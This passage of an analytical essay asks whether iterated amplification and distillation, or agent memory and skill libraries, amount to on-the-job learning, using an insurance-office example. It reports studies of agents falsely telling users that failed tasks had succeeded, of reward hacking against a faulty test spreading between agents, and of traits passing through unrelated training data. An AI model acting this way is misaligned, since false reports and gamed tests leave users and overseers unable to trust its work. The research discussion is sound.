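Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the long-run outcome of such a chain when the learners follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and adjusts these probabilities as data arrive. Suppose each learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the adjusted probabilities. Under mild conditions, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed, because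 the prior influences every learner and the original data enter the chain only once.

Their example has two languages, L1 and L2. Each consists of one utterance, "Gavagai!", which speakers make when they see certain objects. The languages agree about half of the objects, and speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time. Each learner observes one speaker's reaction to one object, and gives L1 a prior probability of 0.6. If the first speaker uses L2, the learner can end up with L1 in three ways:

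- The languages agree about the object, so the reaction reveals nothing and the learner relies on the prior. This contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.
- The languages disagree and the speaker reacts correctly. The learner then picks L1 with a probability of only 0.073, which contributes 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.073 ≈ 0.035.
- The languages disagree and the speaker makes a mistake, so the learner picks L1 with a probability of 0.966. This contributes 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.966 ≈ 0.024.

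The total is about 0.36. Repeating the calculation down the chain gives these results:

| Learner | Chance of L1 if the first speaker used L2 | Chance of L1 if the first speaker used L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3rd | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5th | 0.59 | 0.60 |

By the fifth learner, the language of the first speaker hardly matters.

If learners always choose the more probable language, the outcome is more extreme, and the chain settles on L1 about 95 percent of the time. This holds for any prior for L1 between 0.5 and 0.95, so a slight preference can become near certainty. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as a choice of this kind. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this drift, running such chains with language models to estimate their priors.

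Every learner in the example already sees a new object, so fresh questions alone do not stop the drift. It would stop if learners had fresh evidence about the language, such as by each listening to the original L2 speaker. Each learner's chance of being misled into L1 would then stay at 0.36 for the whole chain, and errors would no longer accumulate. Only more evidence for each learner would lower that chance.

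New objects can help if learners treat them as evidence. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that a chain then settles on languages that reflect both the world and the prior. They also ran chains of 20 people who learned made-up words for 36 squares. The words came to distinguish size when the squares divided into large and small ones, and color when they divided into light and dark ones. They ran only two chains for each set of squares, so this evidence is preliminary.

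In iterated amplification, the evidence comes from *H*'s look-ups and from new transcripts of *H*'s decisions. This was enough for the puzzles, because the look-ups settled every answer. It is less clear whether it is enough for the transit plan, where no look-up can establish how much disruption a cheaper design is worth. *X* gets that judgment from *H*′, which imitates *H*. If the developers stop collecting transcripts from *H*, no outside evidence corrects the judgment.

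Errors can also compound from one level of the tree to the next. According to Christiano and colleagues, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than *X* was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from *X*. Suppose *X* copies the amplified answer correctly 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It would get 99 percent of the smallest powers right, then 97, 93 and 86 percent at the next three levels, and 73 percent of powers from 32 to 63. The real system solved the puzzle, so it must have copied more than 99 percent of answers correctly. Fresh amplification helps because, as *X* improves on the small powers, it receives better answers to learn from on the large ones.

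### Model collapse and growing traits

Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when developers train models on text from earlier models. One cause is that a finite sample can miss rare content. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact cannot pass it on.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treated collapse as a case of iterated learning. They ran Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Among other things, they measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as sentences about giving someone a book and giving someone a prize normally do.

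With no filtering, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a model can seem to be getting more orderly shortly before it deteriorates. Keeping the best 70 percent of the passages prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70 percent did not. A larger model judged the passages by testing whether each was consistent and got its content across to a reader. Guo and colleagues conclude that a chain needs a test of whether its output is useful for something.

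Training models on their own output can have outcomes other than collapse. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each new model is trained on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They gave a model one of seven traits, such as misanthropy, flattery or superstitious optimism, and counted the trait as growing if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth cycle or later.

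When the models learned by imitation and each cycle restarted from the original model, traits usually persisted or faded. They rarely grew, and small changes in the setup could prevent growth. With 24 starting examples, superstitious optimism grew in some runs, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In tests that used whole documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. When traits grew under imitation, the output usually became less coherent, and one superstitious model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

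Preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, gave a different result. Here the model learned to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when the weights carried over from one cycle to the next, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

With enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 cycles under imitation. This is consistent with Griffiths and Kalish, whose learners each saw a single example. A learner who saw hundreds would nearly always identify the speaker's language, so drift toward the prior would take far longer.

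Iterated amplification has some protection against collapse. *X* trains on answers that took several calls and some look-ups to produce, rather than on its own ordinary output. The developers choose the questions, so they can make sure rare ones keep appearing. They can't do this for a rare but valuable way of answering, because they may not know it exists. If nothing outside the system checks the answers, the process is also closer to the unfiltered chains of Guo and colleagues.

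The risk of growing traits may increase as the method moves beyond puzzles. *X* learned by imitation in 2018, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training *X* to score well on it. This approach is closer to the preference training in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow, particularly since *X* keeps its weights from round to round. A fresh amplification in each round would not stop a trait from growing if the helpers already had it.

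### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, even if it has the capacity for both. For example, suppose a network has two weights, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, which both start at 0. It multiplies its first input by *w*<sub>1</sub> and its second by *w*<sub>2</sub>, and adds the results. In lesson A, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is 1. Training raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> at 0.

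In lesson B, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the correct output is 0. Standard training adjusts both weights equally, because both contributed equally to the error. It stops at *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −0.5, which solves lesson B. But the network now outputs 0.5 in lesson A, so it has forgotten half of what it learned there. Weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both lessons. If training alternates between the two, the error halves with each cycle and the weights approach that solution.

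This resembles what Nelson and Winter call remembering by doing, except that a network needs the practice only while it is learning something else. The 2018 training included such practice. Whenever *X* was ready for larger puzzles, the system drew half its puzzles at the new size and the rest from a range that still included the smallest. This mix would have worked as a remedy for forgetting, though Christiano and colleagues do not present it as one.

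Fresh amplification therefore prevents forgetting only for the kinds of questions developers keep asking. If a bank stops including mortgage questions in training, later rounds may overwrite what the model learned about mortgages, much as a firm loses the skills for a product it no longer makes. Reintroducing the questions may not be enough at first, because the amplified system relies on *X* for subanswers, and *X* may no longer answer those correctly either. *H* might have to rebuild the skill from simpler questions.

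In most of their tests, Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model. Restarting limits the growth of unwanted traits, but it also discards everything the model learned in earlier rounds that is not in the new training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired a preference for cats too, and named them when asked about its favorite animal.

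Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in Google's Gemma 3. Researchers disagree about how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot easily test this explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable.

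Firms also pass on unexplained habits, such as the gun crew's three-second pause. Newcomers to the crew and the expert who watched the film could see that pause, whereas someone reading the teacher model's numbers would find nothing about cats.

Repeating amplification would not remove such a trait. The helpers in each round are copies of the current model, so a trait in *X* could influence the new training data as easily as the old. An overseer who read every subanswer might notice nothing wrong. The puzzles left little room for this influence because each question had one correct answer, so *X*'s answers could carry almost no other information. But a long report on a transit plan can express the same conclusion in many ways, and the choice among them could carry a trait that neither the overseer nor the developers intended to pass on.

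## Whether distillation amounts to learning on the job

Training can carry a skill, a fact or an unwanted trait from one round to the next, so a distilled model keeps something from earlier work. To count as on-the-job learning, a lesson has to come from the results of the worker's own actions, cover facts about the workplace, be available for the next task, and persist as later lessons are learned. An imaginary insurance office, where one client's invoices always contain the same error, helps show how far a system of model calls can meet these conditions.

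The client rents out vans, repairs them itself after accidents, and bills the office for the work. Its invoicing software adds 10 percent sales tax to prices that already include the tax, so a repair that should cost the office $1,100 appears as $1,210. Nobody could find the error from the invoice alone, because the prices look like ordinary pre-tax prices and the arithmetic is correct.

### One error, with and without people

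In an ordinary office, a clerk pays the $1,210. Two weeks later the client's bookkeeper returns $110 with a letter explaining that the software will keep making this mistake until the company replaces it next year. From then on the clerk divides this client's totals by 1.1 and tells the people nearby to do the same. Within a month, colleagues who never saw the letter are doing it too.

The clerk passes all four tests. The lesson came from a payment the clerk had made, it concerned one client, it applied to the very next invoice, and it left the clerk's knowledge of other clients intact. The office can still lose this knowledge if the clerk resigns without telling anyone. If the client fixes its software early, staff may also keep dividing by 1.1 when they no longer should, much as the gun crew kept pausing for horses it no longer had.

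Suppose a decomposition tree does the clerk's job and nobody distills anything. One call reads the insurance policy, another compares the repairs with the accident report, a third checks the arithmetic, and the call at the top approves $1,210. The bookkeeper's letter starts a new tree, whose calls work out what happened and record the $110 correctly. During that task, the system has learned a local fact from the result of its own action. But it doesn't retain that fact after the calls end, so it approves $1,210 again for the same client's next invoice.

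The lesson is also harder to work out for a tree than for a clerk, who remembers approving the payment. In the tree, one call may have checked the arithmetic without the client's name, while another had the name but not the figures. Somebody has to trace the bad result back through the calls and decide which of them should have acted differently, although each had only part of the information.

### The argument for yes

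The argument for calling distillation on-the-job learning is that, after distillation, a single call can do work that previously took a tree of calls, and that the gains from successive rounds build on one another. On this view, a worker whose past work keeps improving its future work is learning on the job.

Both premises held in the 2018 puzzles, but the evidence is weaker for more varied tasks. The gains last only if training continues to include the older kinds of question.

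The conclusion is less secure, because "past work" can mean two things. *X* does learn from its own work, in that it trains on answers its earlier calls helped to produce. Chess players improve in a similar way when they analyze positions alone at home. A clerk who once spent an afternoon working out how two policies should share the cost of one accident will settle the next such claim in minutes, even without any feedback from outside the office. Much of what people gain in their first years in a job may be of this kind. But the clerk could not have learned about the sales tax through analysis alone and needed the letter to find out.

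Suppose the developers distill the tree on general questions, using policies and invoices from hundreds of offices and a fresh context for each question, as in the 2018 experiments. After some rounds, *X* can check an invoice in one call instead of twenty. It may also learn that charging tax twice is a common mistake and look for signs of it. This client's invoices show none, so *X* still approves the $1,210, but faster than before.

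### The argument for no

The opposite case rests on the fact that training changes the weights only through the amplified system's answers. Apart from chance, those answers depend only on the question and its context, the overseer, the current model, and any data that the overseer or the model consults. A fact that appears in none of these can affect the answers, and therefore the weights, only by chance.

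Suppose two offices are identical in all the information available to the system, but the van company's prices already include tax in one, making the right payment $1,100, and exclude it in the other, making the right payment $1,210. In both offices, the system looks up the same records, and its questions and answers have the same probabilities. Any given set of weights is therefore as likely to result from training in one office as in the other. *X* might guess that the client charges tax twice, but it would be just as likely to guess this in the office where it is false. Further rounds do not help, because each begins with models that have no information about which office they are in.

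The remaining premise is that weights change between rounds, not between tasks. Even if the bookkeeper's letter reaches the training data, *X* will pay the wrong amount on every invoice that arrives before the next round ends.

The reasoning about what can reach the weights is sound, but it applies to people as well, since no clerk can learn a fact that leaves no trace in anything the clerk sees. The clerk learns about the tax because the letter arrives as part of the job, so whether a distilled system could learn the same thing depends largely on whether someone arranges for it to receive such letters. The delay depends on a schedule that developers can change. The argument therefore counts against distillation as Christiano and colleagues ran it in 2018, when the contexts were random puzzles and the answers had no consequences for the system to learn from, but it does not rule out a version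 that trains on the results of real work.

### Workers who last a day

Christiano defended the method against a related objection the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is a long critique with Christiano's replies inserted in the text, and the argument continued in the comments.

As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each simulated person in the tree could work for at most a day, because collecting enough training examples would be impossible if each took a month. The method could then amplify only what a person can show in a day. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of a worker who knows arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that takes a good command of calculus to understand. They might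 pass symbols around according to rules, but then only the whole arrangement would understand the method.

Yudkowsky's main worry was safety, because good people who carry out steps they don't understand can still produce a bad result. But the example also raises a question about know-how. When a subject takes years to learn, what has been learned so far has to be stored somewhere.

Christiano thought the dispute was about whether mental work can be divided, and wanted to settle it by experiment. In the comments below Yudkowsky's critique, Christiano asked a skeptic whether 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, could replace one scientist who worked for a year. The skeptic thought they plausibly could, but doubted that scientists with only ten minutes each could do the same. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two absorbing what the others have found and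 the rest adding to it. Nobody can absorb much in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have to be spread across many people, none of whom held enough of it to understand what it meant. Another commenter feared that on the most creative problems, catching up might take even the whole week.

Distillation shortens the handover because each call starts with whatever earlier rounds put into the weights and does not have to read it first. Current language models also start with far more than arithmetic, because developers have trained them on a lot of written mathematics. That training weakens Yudkowsky's objection about learning calculus, but it does not help with the van company's tax, which no textbook covers.

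The experiments went more slowly than Christiano expected. In 2018 he thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he replied that they had not materialized. Work on easier questions, in physics, was making reasonable progress but was well behind what he had hoped for.

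### Skill locked in a trained brain

Splitting a task among many people can also fail to use skills the overseer already has, a difficulty Christiano credits to Wei Dai in the comments under Yudkowsky's critique. A person may have learned a task in a way that leaves the method only in their brain, and they can use it only on the kind of input they learned it from. A tree that gives each person a small fragment never supplies that input, so it never benefits from the skill.

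Suppose the insurance office has a clerk who can recognize a padded repair bill after a minute with the whole file but cannot say how. If a tree splits the file among fifty copies of this clerk, no copy sees the combination of details that would arouse suspicion. The transcripts then contain no trace of the skill, so neither *H*′ nor *X* can learn it from them. Giving each copy the whole file would bring the skill back but defeat the purpose of splitting the work.

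Christiano accepted that amplification could recover such a skill only by learning it again from scratch. If the skill depends on facts about the outside world, the system also has to get those facts from the outside world. Christiano did not think this defeated the method, because it was meant to produce a good policy for handling data rather than to store such facts. A policy here is a rule that takes in whatever information is available and returns an action. The developers can do without the overseer's private knowledge if they give the policy access to the information it needs. Christiano cared about whether a tree of people who had never trained for the task could still work out what to do with that information.

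On this view, *X* needs to have learned to check a client's correspondence before approving a payment, and somebody needs to supply the correspondence. *X* would then find the letter and pay $1,100 without having known anything about the van company. This is a reasonable way to run an office, but it gives up part of the claim that distillation is on-the-job learning, because the weights would hold the general skill of using letters while the knowledge about this client stayed in the letter. So by Christiano's own account, distillation is not supposed to cover the part of the job that is specific to one workplace.

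Supplying the data may also be difficult. A letter about sales tax is short and clear, but the clerk learned to spot padded bills by seeing thousands of bills and finding out, months later, which were dishonest. Each call would need all of those cases or a very good summary of them. Interviewing the clerk would help only partly, because the questions would have to be split into small pieces across the tree, which would lose whatever the clerk notices only in the whole. Even with the right documents in its context, a model may lack the skill to use them, as the banking test suggested.

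### Learning during the game

One exchange in the comments on Yudkowsky's critique is about the time between rounds of distillation. A commenter pointed out that the network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo trains only between games. While searching one line of play, the program may find that some kind of attack fails, but this doesn't change its intuition when it searches another line where the same attack looks promising. The commenter imagined a better program that would refine its intuition while considering the current position. This would need links between neighboring branches of the search, whereas calls in a decomposition tree exchange messages only with the calls directly above and below them.

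Christiano replied that distillation produces the network from the tree, and that the network is not part of amplification. He also did not think the sideways links were necessary, because a branch that needs to know what another branch found can rerun all of that other branch as a subtask.

Doing this literally would take an excessive number of runs. Suppose there are twenty branches in sequence, and each reruns all the earlier ones, along with everything those reran. The second branch takes two runs, the third takes four, and the twentieth takes 524,288. Christiano accepted this because *X* stands in for most of the tree, so nobody runs all of it.

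The reply works for anything that a branch found by thinking or by looking at material that is still available, but it does not work for events. Suppose the van company's bookkeeper telephones about the tax while one branch is handling a claim. Another branch, working on a second claim from the same client, can rerun the first claim any number of times without reproducing the call. Unless somebody recorded the call, the second claim goes out at the wrong amount.

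The commenter's point therefore holds for on-the-job learning, even if Christiano is right about the tree as a way to compute. A human clerk who sees three odd invoices in a morning becomes suspicious of the fourth without deciding to. *X* judges the fourth invoice the same way as the first, unless its context includes the other three.

### A year of study and 8,000 short visits

Defenders of iterated amplification sometimes describe a large tree as equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. One dispute over that comparison involved the example of a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve but knows no law, while a lawyer knows the law but has only a rough idea of what the owner wants. The contract they write together is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert. The owner could gain that expertise by studying the relevant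 law for a year. Defenders hope that a large enough team of copies of the owner, each working briefly, could do as well.

A working year of about 2,000 hours equals 8,000 fifteen-minute visits, so the tree can easily match the total time. But nobody in the tree studies for a year, and critics of the comparison saw no reason to expect the same result from a bureaucracy of people who each visit briefly.

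Whether distillation amounts to learning on the job depends on the task. Choosing where to buy a house is easy to divide into parts. One copy can look into a neighborhood's schools and another its prices, a third can use their reports to judge the neighborhood as a whole, and a copy at the top can compare the neighborhoods. Each report is short, and a copy can write one without having studied the other neighborhoods. Learning law is harder to divide, because what a student learns in the spring changes how the student reads a case in the autumn. Defenders of the comparison agreed that it assumes problems divide into manageable parts, and that nobody yet knew how far this was true.

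Distillation gives them a better answer than a tree of calls alone would. If *X* trains on simple legal questions first and harder ones later, the rounds can partly replace the student's year, because calls in the tenth round start with what *X* learned in the first nine. *X* learned about permutations this way. But the owner also learns from how the contracts turn out, such as which clause a supplier later exploited, and that requires dealing with suppliers as well as reading.

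Another skeptical comparison is with a meeting, where someone may sit silently for half an hour and then speak up because a colleague has suggested something that failed last week. Much of what an experienced person contributes is a response to a cue that nobody could have foreseen. In a tree, each worker presents a report and leaves, so nobody hears anything important the worker would have said later.

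The comparison is fair to a tree without distillation, but less so to a distilled one. Every call has access to what training has put into the weights, and the right cue can bring it out without a request. If the tax correction were in the weights, the van company's name on an invoice would be enough to bring it out. A letter in a file helps only if a call searches for it. So it matters whether the system keeps a local fact in its weights or its records, even if both would give the right answer to the right question.

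### Imitating someone who is still learning

Distillation is a form of imitation, and some AI researchers argue that imitation cannot teach a model to keep learning. Suppose developers record everything a clerk does for a year and train a model to predict it. In January the clerk pays the van company $1,210, and in March pays $1,100 for the same repair. The model can learn that the payments changed. The following year, another client starts making a different mistake. The clerk will adapt because the clerk's brain keeps changing. The model's weights are fixed after training, so it can adjust only within its context. To keep up with the clerk for months, it would have to learn in context what training normally teaches by changing the weights.

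One reply is that developers could imitate how the clerk learns as well as what the clerk has learned. They would start with a program that changes as it works, then tune the settings that control how it changes until its behavior over the whole year, before and after the letter, matched the clerk's. This could work in principle, but the finished program would still need something that changes while it runs, perhaps its weights or a sufficiently rich internal state. Ordinary text in the context is probably not enough, though a vast amount of written reasoning might be.

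This reply raises the question of why anyone would bother with repeated rounds of distillation. If developers could copy a person's way of learning so well, they could copy one good researcher and run a million copies at a hundred times human speed. The answer given is that a copy might not stay faithful for long. No human has ever worked for 1,000 years, so nobody could say what a faithful copy should be doing by then. Running many copies for shorter periods would be powerful but expensive, so other ways of improving them are worth exploring.

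The original objection seems right about the 2018 method. *X* trained on separate pairs of questions and answers, not on sequences of events, so it could not have learned to change its answers in response to them. The reply shows that imitation need not have this limit, but it does so by adding a part that keeps changing during use, which the 2018 method lacks. Developers could make a more modest change by including training examples in which a letter about a client's error comes before one of that client's invoices, so that *X* learns to act on such letters. This would produce the kind of policy Christiano wanted, and it would work for any new client, but only while the letter is in the context.

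### Training on the office's own records

In the remaining version of the case, the developers distill the tree on this one office's invoices, payments, refunds and letters. For each invoice, they ask the amplified system how much to pay and let it search the letters before it answers. They then train *X* to give the same answer from the invoice alone. Because *X* is not given the letter, it has to store the correction in its weights, as the student models of Snell and colleagues did with their task numbers.

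Several things can go wrong. If *H*′ never learned to search the letters, the amplified system will answer $1,210, and training will make *X* more confident of the wrong amount. *X* may also learn the wrong cue. If the van company is the only client that bills for vans, *X* could tie the correction to vans instead of the company's name, and underpay the next client that bills for them. The developers can prevent this with practice invoices for vans from other clients, but only if they anticipate the problem. One letter is also very little to train on, so someone has to supplement it with many invoices of different sizes.

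The client might instead return $110 each time without a letter explaining why. The developers could then train a separate model directly on the office's payments and refunds, and let the overseer consult it. The model would predict that about 9 percent of any payment to this client will come back. The overseer could use this figure to correct the payment without knowing the cause, and distillation could pass the correction on to *X*. The system could then learn things nobody has written down, but the overseer would be relying on a prediction it could not explain, which weakens the check that iterated amplification was meant to provide.

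Whether *X* learns on the job also depends on whose results the records contain. When the developers first train *X*, the letters are replies to payments that human clerks made, so *X* learns from its predecessors, like a newcomer trained by the outgoing clerk. It starts to learn from its own work only when the records include what happened to payments the system itself approved.

| Arrangement | Draws on the results of its own work | Covers facts about this office | Usable on the next task | Accumulates |
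|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while someone who knows is still there |
| Tree without distillation | Within one task | Within one task | No | No |
| Tree distilled on general questions | Only on its own reasoning and look-ups | No | General skill only, after the next round | General skill only, if older questions keep appearing |
| Tree distilled on the office's records | Yes, once they show what happened to its own payments | Yes | Only after the next round | Yes, if older cases keep appearing |

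A firm can learn even when no one person does all of the learning. At the car plant, one person could notice a problem and another could fix it. By that standard, the office and its developers in the last arrangement can together learn on the job, even though the developers gather the records, write the practice invoices and decide when to train. The model can't do so alone, because it does not choose what it trains on.

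The delay remains a problem. Suppose the van company sends five invoices a week for repairs of the same size and the developers train once every four weeks. If the letter arrives just too late for one round, *X* will overpay about twenty more invoices, or $2,200 in all, before the next round corrects it. A clerk would have overpaid none of them. Training on the office's records therefore fails the test that learning be usable on the next task when that task is tomorrow's invoice.

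The same schedule would be fast enough for less frequent work. If the system audited this client once a year, a lesson from one audit would be in the weights eleven months before the next. Whether distillation amounts to learning on the job therefore depends partly on how often the work recurs. For audits, it does if the results of earlier audits reach the training data, the training questions come from the same client, and later rounds keep including them. For daily invoices, the developers would also have to train between one invoice and the next, or give *X* the letter to read in the meantime.

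The delay matters again when the client replaces its software. The bookkeeper sends an email, and the clerk stops dividing by 1.1 that morning. *X* still divides the now correct $1,100 by 1.1 and pays $1,000. It keeps underpaying until another round of training removes the correction.

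## Other places to keep what was learned

When a model reads a client's email, it can leave a note for later calls, so the insurance office can act on the email before the next round of training. Developers can also build up a library of procedures, which is external memory like the notes, or change a model's weights while people are using it.

### Notes from one call to the next

An agent can keep notes by writing down what it has learned at the end of each task. When a new task begins, the software either copies the whole file of notes into the context or searches it for the notes that seem most relevant. In the simplest version, the agent continues in the same conversation, so the full record of its earlier tasks stays in its context. In principle, note-keeping passes all four tests of on-the-job learning: a note can record the result of the agent's own action, it can record a fact about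 one office, the next call can read it, and a new note doesn't overwrite an old one.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such experience helps and how much it hurts once it is out of date. They built a simple calendar, task list and mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, priority 1 was the most urgent in one version of the task list, and priority 4 was the most urgent in the other. Some agents completed a task successfully and then received a similar one, either on the same version or, without notice, on the other. Other agents received only the second task. All agents could search the current documentation.

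Experience helped most when the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Agents without experience had to guess and succeeded in 63 percent of tasks. Agents with experience of the same version succeeded every time, because the user had explained the numbering in the earlier request. When the version had changed, experienced agents succeeded in only 23 percent of tasks, a lower rate than agents without experience.

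Even with complete documentation, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 percent of tasks, depending on the change, while agents without experience succeeded in at least 88 percent. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the new name in its context but used the old one. The calendar ignored the unfamiliar field and saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled. With complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed attempts.

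At most 6 percent of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting. They resemble Nelson and Winter's American driver in London, whose skill is intact but no longer suits the roads. The failure occurred with conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result afterwards helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

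Agents also copied good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier history by hand and included one checking step, agents repeated the check and avoided most of the failures. Several of the six models were lightweight versions, so stronger models might check more often without an example.

### Habits that spread through a shared record

Agents that work in teams can also pick up habits from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete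 the task. An agent could still cheat by writing code to return the wrong answer that the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file of code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labeled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so the cheats were labeled accepted and the honest work rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

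Newcomers to a firm learn, in much the same way, that the usual standard differs from the official one. The acceptance label explains part of the effect, since adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But rejection gave little protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. This may be because the record still contains a method that works.

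When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, the warning was less effective if the cheat had already been recorded as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On another, no other agent cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

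These habits passed between agents without retraining, but they carried over poorly through written notes. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. A useful habit might be lost in the same way, since the writer may not think to mention it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a training set. A cheat could enter one during distillation if developers trained a model on everything a team's automatic checks had accepted.

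### Libraries of procedures

Agent developers use "skill" to mean a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task requires it. A script has an advantage over a note because it carries out the same steps each time, whether or not the agent understands them. The tool at the car plant that held a part straight for whoever did the job had the same advantage.

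Good skills improve agents' performance substantially, but agents do not reliably write good ones. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers 87 tasks, skills prepared by people raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points across three set-ups. To test whether agents could prepare the skills themselves, the researchers had one session write skills for a task, then gave a fresh session those skills and nothing else from the first. The pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than that of agents with no skills.

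Later work suggests that written procedures can work and that the earlier drafts were at fault. With *Skill∞* (2026), a method for improving skills automatically, agents scored 60.7 percent on the same benchmark. Agents using skills prepared by people scored 56.4 percent, agents without skills 45.5 percent, and agents using their own unrevised skills 42.9 percent. Without its self-improvement step, the method scored 55.9 percent. Skills prepared by people still did better than the full method in three of the eight kinds of work.

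A skill library clearly passes two of the four tests, because the next call can use it and new skills need not displace old ones. It can hold facts about one workplace if somebody writes them in. It draws on the agent's own results only if someone revises the skills after seeing how the work turned out, and an agent that writes a one-off guide for its successor skips that step.

Condensing experience can lose useful detail. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several ways of turning records of past tasks into strategies or workflows with putting the raw records of the most similar tasks into the context. The condensed versions could do better on websites, but several did worse when the agent had to operate software tools. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents with their earlier work left in the context outperformed dedicated memory systems. Agents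 often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned.

Researchers can easily credit a memory system with ability the model already had. To avoid this, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares two identical agents on a series of research tasks. One keeps its session and files from task to task, while the other starts each task afresh, so any difference comes from what the first agent retained. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even then, the gain could come from the conversation history, the state of the tools or the memory system. Researchers can separate these by clearing the memory or preventing the agent from reading it.

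Few tests examine both how agents write records and how they use them later. *Harness the Memory* (2026) evaluates memory systems broadly, but no benchmark in its main suite makes later sessions depend on what the agent itself wrote in earlier ones. Much of the evidence on agents' memory is therefore about how they use records that came from elsewhere, while an agent learning on the job must also write its own.

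### A text fitted to the data

Notes work when the lesson is short, like a client's email. It isn't clear that they work for a skill such as a clerk's ability to spot padded repair bills. In 2020 Christiano proposed a method for such cases, called learning the prior. It stores what is learned from a large body of data in a text that people can examine, with help from AI if the text is long.

Suppose *D* is a set of past cases, each with a question *x* and its answer *y*, and developers want to predict the answers to new questions. Normally they would train a network on *D*, and its predictions would depend partly on its implicit assumptions about which patterns are likely to continue. Nobody chose those assumptions, and Christiano regards this as a safety problem. A person who had read all of *D* would make more sensible assumptions, but *D* is too large for anyone to read.

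Christiano therefore introduces a text, *Z*, that contains background knowledge. A person makes two kinds of judgment about it. One is how plausible *Z* is before seeing any data, written Prior(*Z*). The other is how likely an answer *y* would be to a question *x* if *Z* were true. Developers train a model *f* to imitate the second kind of judgment, and then search for the *Z* that maximizes

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

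where the sum covers every case in *D*. The first term favors texts that people find believable, and the second favors texts that would have predicted the data. To answer a new question, *f* reads it together with the winning text.

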